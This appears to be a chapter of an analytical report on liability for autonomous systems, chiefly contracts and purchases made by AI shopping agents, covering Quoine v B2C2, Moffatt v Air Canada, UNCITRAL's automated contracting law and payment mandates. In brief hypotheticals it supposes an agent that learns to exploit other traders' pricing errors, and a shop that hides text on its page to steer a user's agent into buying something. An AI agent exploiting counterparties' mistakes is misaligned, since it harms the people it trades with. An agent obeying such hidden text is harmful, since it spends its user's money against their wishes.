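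This reply works less well if the weapon passed thorough tests and the commander used it as instructed. The state can still compensate the victims and withdraw the weapon without proving that any individual deserves blame. Designers and the officials who approve a weapon may also bear more responsibility than its operators. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that brittle or opaque systems are design problems rather than operator problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service.

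Sparrow can accept all this and still say, correctly, that in some cases nobody deserves blame for a killing. But the same is true when a well-made bomb goes astray because of a rare fault, and few people conclude that armies may never use bombs. His argument is strongest against weapons that learn or choose in ways testing cannot reveal and that an army uses where civilians or surrendering soldiers may be present. It is weak against a system that shoots only at incoming missiles.

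The Patriot shootings were accidents and not war crimes, and they do not fit Sparrow's argument well, because people had foreseen the danger. Responsibility was spread among those who wrote the classification criteria, planned the training, failed to fix the IFF system and chose automatic mode. The directive's senior review could help by putting particular officials' names to a decision to use a weapon, but the directive exempts many defensive systems like Patriot from that review.

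In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army about how it was using Patriot's automatic mode. After the shootings he gave a copy to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A technical specialist on the investigating team read it and told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war.

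## Purchases and contracts made by software agents

A contract normally binds people because they agreed to it, so it is not obvious how a contract made by two programs can bind someone who did not know about it at the time. The law also has to decide who may reverse a mistaken sale, and who bears the loss if nobody can.

These questions now affect ordinary shoppers. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. The agents can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. The order is the binding action because it commits the user to pay.

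### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

A leading case on contracts between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, constantly offering to buy and sell to keep the market active. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its trading program, which could then no longer read prices on other exchanges and stopped making new offers. Over the next six days, the remaining offers to sell ether, a cryptocurrency that customers could buy with bitcoin, ran low.

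Two other programs then responded as designed. Quoine's platform monitored customers who had borrowed ether by calculating the cost of buying it back. With so few offers left, it classed two customers as at risk of being unable to repay and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The trading firm B2C2 had a program that based its prices on other people's offers and could not run without any. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had therefore given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, compared with a market price of about 0.04.

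On 19 April the programs made 13 trades, in which B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin. At the market price, that ether was worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine's platform settled the trades automatically and left the buyers with negative balances, because they did not own enough bitcoin to pay. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although under its terms a filled order was "irreversible". B2C2 sued. A tighter price limit would have prevented the dispute, but Boonen had chosen a fallback price that he thought was low enough not to trigger a circuit breaker on the platform.

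### What the programmer knew

Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side didn't know but should have, and behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what people knew when they made the contract, but here nobody knew that the programs were making one.

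Four of the five judges looked instead at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. Both programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so B2C2's program could only do what Boonen had designed it to do. The judges asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he had set out to exploit such a mistake. They also considered anything he learned after writing the program but before the trades, so a trader who discovers a fault and leaves the program running to profit from it cannot rely on having written it innocently.

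Boonen had set the fallback mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had thought a trade at that price was unlikely and had not considered in any detail how one might come about. The majority concluded that he neither knew nor should have known of the buyers' mistake.

The majority said that a programmer only needs to have foreseen the type of mistake, in reply to commentators who had objected that no programmer can foresee a particular future mistake. The reply is reasonable, but the test is still hard for the mistaken party to meet.

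The majority also held that the buyers had not been mistaken about a term of the contract, because the software on their side had accepted the price exactly as designed. They had mistakenly assumed that the platform would work properly. The judges relied on an English case from 1871 about a buyer who wanted old oats and received new ones. Under that case, a buyer who merely assumes that the oats are old must take them anyway, but the seller can't insist on the sale if he knows the buyer thinks old oats were promised.

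Quoine therefore had to compensate B2C2 for reversing the trades, and a court would decide the amount later. Quoine had posted a notice on its website reserving the right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but had not drawn customers' attention to the notice clearly enough to make it part of their contracts. In the majority's view, traders who choose to deal through programs give up the chance to review each contract before it binds them.

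### The email at 6.15 the next morning

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He thought a court should ask what a reasonable trader who knew the state of the market would have thought of the trades. B2C2's reaction made this easy to answer, because at 6.15 the next morning Boonen sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine cancel the trades, because B2C2 recognised the error at once and nobody had suggested that reversing them would harm B2C2 or anyone else.

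The majority gave the email little weight because Boonen had sent it after the trades. They thought his surprise, if anything, suggested that he had not planned to exploit such an error.

The majority's rule makes trades more certain, which matters because programs can resell what they buy within seconds. B2C2's program had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Mance accepted that a court could refuse to reverse a trade if the reversal would harm an innocent third party.

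Mance's test seems better for an error this obvious, since few honest traders would expect to keep a price 250 times the market's. It would be harder to apply to a price 20% above the market's, which could be an error or a response to sudden news.

### When nobody wrote the rule

The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

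Suppose B2C2 had instead used a neural network trained on years of trading records, and the network had offered ether at 10 bitcoin. A court could not find the line of code that set the price or ask its author why. The engineers might never have thought about a market with no offers. If the court looked only at what the engineers knew, the buyers would almost always lose, even if the network had learned that mistaken buyers appear in thin markets and that it could profit from them.

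Whether a program is deterministic matters less than the judgment suggests. Engineers can make a neural network give the same output whenever it receives the same input, but they still would not have chosen its prices. Boonen's knowledge was useful to the court because he had written a particular rule for reasons he could explain.

It may also be unclear whose knowledge should count when one company trains a model, another builds a shopping agent with it, and a user gives the agent a one-line instruction. A court could look at what each of them learned from tests and records. If a company kept selling an agent after its own tests showed that the agent exploited other people's pricing errors, the majority's approach might still work, because it covers knowledge gained after programming. Mance's test would not need such evidence, because it depends on how the trade would look to a reasonable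 trader.

*Agentic commerce*, an analysis by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, raises a more basic doubt about whether the user has agreed to anything. It quotes the legal scholar L.H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intention to support a contractual promise. If courts accepted this, a user who told an agent to "buy something nice for my sister" might not have to pay for what it ordered. The shop would then bear the risk of an instruction it had never seen, which seems unfair because the user chose both the agent and the words.

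### An airline and its chatbot

Software can also cost its owner money by making a wrong statement, as in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that a customer could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but it linked to a page that stated the opposite. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied six days after buying the first, but the airline refused the reduction.

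Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that customers had no reason to trust one part less than another. It awarded Moffatt interest, fees and C$650.88, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the reduced fares.

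The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, although the decision is often described as binding the airline to its chatbot's promise. The finding meant that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate and that Moffatt had lost money by relying on them. Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal did not need to know. Nobody had to show what a programmer knew or intended either, so the same reasoning would apply to a chatbot based on a learned model.

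Higher courts do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal's decision, and Air Canada presented its case poorly, relying on terms in its contract with passengers without submitting them as evidence. A company with a clear and fair warning about its chatbot might do better, although customers could still ask why it offered a chatbot they should not trust.

### Laws that make the user answer

Most US states have long had a rule for agreements made by software. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) treats an "electronic agent", a program that acts without a person reviewing what it does, as a tool of whoever uses it. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted this model statute, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

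Section 14 of the Act allows two such programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions", as the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction* puts it. A program can also form a contract with a person, such as someone ordering a book from an online shop.

The drafters had fairly predictable software in mind. In one of their examples, a carmaker's computer orders parts when certain conditions arise, and a supplier's computer accepts the order because it meets the supplier's conditions. Each company chose its own conditions, so the contract is easy to treat as theirs. But the drafters also foresaw programs that might learn from experience and change their own instructions, and they left courts to adapt the definition.

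The Act leaves most of the law of mistake unchanged. Its main exception, in section 10, protects people who make an error while dealing with someone else's program, such as ordering 11 books instead of one, if the program gave them no chance to correct it. This probably would not protect a Dots user, because the user's own agent would have made the error.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It explicitly covers learned models, since it applies to both deterministic and non-deterministic systems. Countries have to enact it before it has any force. An overview that UNCITRAL (2026) updated in September lists which countries have enacted its older model laws but does not yet cover this one.

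Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute automated actions to a person. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. In the official guide published with the law, UNCITRAL (2025) suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user does not need to have known about the particular action.

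Attribution only identifies the person behind an action. Other law decides whether that person must pay and, according to the guide, whether a user can claim against the company that supplied the system. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on how to establish what a user of such a system intended or knew, but left this to judges because national laws vary so much.

### Unexpected actions

Under Article 8 of the Model Law, the other party cannot rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. UNCITRAL printed the article in square brackets to show that countries may leave it out.

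Suppose a shop's AI system offers a €1,200 laptop for €12, and a customer notices the price and orders 50. The shop could probably refuse to deliver if it could not reasonably have expected the system to offer that price, because the customer should have recognised the error. If the system offered the laptop for €1,020, the shop would probably have to honour the price, because customers often see discounts of 15%.

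Article 8 is harder to apply when programs act for both buyer and seller. In the Quoine case, the buyers could argue that they had no reason to expect a price of 10 bitcoin. B2C2 should have known this if the test is what a trader would have realised on seeing the price, but perhaps not if the test is what people could have known while their programs traded overnight. Article 8 does not make clear which test applies, so judges could disagree about it as they did in Singapore.

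Businesses can avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing on their own rules, which would take priority over Article 8. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft standard terms for this purpose. The draft was written for the European Law Institute, which had not approved it by late May. Consumers usually can't negotiate such terms with a shop, so the institute's separate rules on consumers' digital assistants, adopted in 2025, may matter more for personal agents.

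An early lawsuit over a shopping agent concerns a separate issue, whether the agent may use a shop's site. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser could shop through customers' Amazon accounts. Amazon objected that it had not allowed the agent to use its site, while Perplexity argued that a customer's agent should have the same access as the customer. Rules that make users responsible for their agents' purchases do not settle this dispute, because they do not require a shop to deal with those agents.

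### A signed basket or a signed limit

If a user denies agreeing to a purchase, the shop and the bank need a record of what the user approved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, creates such records, called "mandates". Each one carries a cryptographic signature that shows whether anyone has altered it.

If the user is present, the agent fills a basket, the shop confirms the contents and price, and the user signs a cart mandate for that basket. This is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because the agent cannot complete the purchase without the signature. The user can check the purchase before it goes through, a chance that the traders on Quoine's platform had given up. However, the tests of coding agents suggest that people who approve many requests will miss some bad ones.

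A user who will be away can sign an intent mandate in advance. It states what the agent may buy, limits such as a maximum price, and when the mandate expires. The agent can then buy as soon as it finds something that matches. A separate payment mandate shows the bank or card network that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

A price limit caps what the user can lose on one purchase, but it does not ensure that the agent buys the right thing. The signature shows only that the user approved the mandate's wording, which may differ from what they meant. In the first version of the protocol, the shopping agent writes the description and the user confirms it, so a user in a hurry could sign a description that misstates what they want.

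### A ticket to the wrong Portland

Suppose a woman in Chicago wants to visit her sister in Portland, Maine. She signs an intent mandate for a return flight to "Portland" from 12 to 15 March, costing no more than $400. At three in the morning, her agent buys a non-refundable $310 ticket to Portland, Oregon. The ticket is useless to her, although it meets every condition in the mandate.

She would have a contract with the airline under section 14. Her mistake concerns the destination, a fundamental term, but the airline had no reason to suspect a mistake. She would therefore lose under the test of the majority in the Singapore Court of Appeal, and also under Mance's, because a reasonable airline would see nothing odd about a flight from Chicago to Oregon. Article 8 would not help her either, for the same reason.

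Her bank would probably treat the payment as authorised, because she had signed the mandate and the agent had stayed within it. Her best chance of a refund is to notice quickly. US rules generally let passengers cancel a flight within 24 hours without penalty if they booked directly with the airline at least a week before departure. After 24 hours, the airline keeps the $310.

She could then try to recover the money from the company that supplies the agent. If a human travel agent had confused the two cities, she could have argued that they were careless. She could similarly argue that the software should have asked which Portland she meant, since it had access to her sister's address in her emails. The company would reply that she signed a mandate naming only "Portland", and its terms might limit what it has to pay. Unless it has promised to cover such errors, she will probably bear the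 loss, since few people would sue over $310.

The company could absorb these losses more easily than she could. If one purchase in 200 went wrong, to use an invented rate, and each error cost $310 on average, an extra charge of $1.55 per purchase would cover the losses. Users who knew they were covered might give less careful instructions. But only the company can change the agent so that it asks about ambiguous cities, and paying for the errors would give it a reason to do so.

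If she had instead approved a particular basket showing "Portland, OR", she could have spotted the error. If she had missed it, her claim against the company would have been weaker, because she would have agreed to that exact flight. Approval screens can therefore protect the company legally even when users barely read them.

The outcome would be different if someone else had caused the error. If the airline's website had wrongly listed the flight as going to Maine, she could argue, as Moffatt did, that she had relied on the airline's misleading statement. If a fraudulent shop had hidden text on its page to make her agent buy something, Article 8 would probably stop the shop from enforcing the sale, because the shop would have known that she didn't expect the purchase. She might still be unable to get her money back.

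### Closing off "the AI did it"

Air Canada's argument would fail under AB 316, a California law that has applied since January 2026 to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system. The law also stops insurers from blaming harm on the system's autonomy. Similarly, under Article 10 of the UNCITRAL Model Law, using an automated system does not by itself excuse anyone for breaking the law.

AB 316 removes a defence but does not create a new right to compensation. The woman with the wrong ticket would still have to show that the supplier broke its contract or was negligent. The supplier could still argue that it could not have foreseen the loss, or that she was partly at fault for not naming the state.

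AB 316 bars a developer from claiming that its agent acted alone, but the developer may still claim that no reasonable developer would have predicted what the agent did. This appeal to foreseeability could bring back part of the argument that the law excludes. Matthias's responsibility gap rests on a similar claim. A court is less likely to accept that the agent's action was unforeseeable if the developer's own tests had revealed such errors.

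AB 316 also does not say how to divide blame among the company that trained the model, the company that built the agent and the business that used it. Each can argue that the others were partly at fault, and the user may be unable to tell which of them made the mistake.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim against manufacturers. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

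The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for professional purposes. If a defective agent deleted a family's photographs, the family could claim for the loss. A company could not claim under the directive if an agent deleted its customer database, and neither could the woman with the wrong ticket, because she lost only money. Contract law and ordinary negligence will therefore still govern most bad purchases.

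Manufacturers remain liable for defects that arise after a sale if they still control the software, for example through updates. They generally cannot avoid liability by arguing that a product changed because it kept learning. They may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence.

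A business that only uses an AI system is usually not a manufacturer under the directive, but it can become one by substantially modifying the system outside the original manufacturer's control. Otherwise, anyone harmed by the business's careless use of the system has to rely on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

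It may also be hard to decide which rules apply to an agent that its developer updates every few weeks. An agent already on the market before the deadline falls under the EU's 1985 product liability rules, which do not mention software. A substantial modification can bring it under the new directive, but courts will have to decide whether replacing the underlying model, or merely giving the agent permission to spend money, is substantial.
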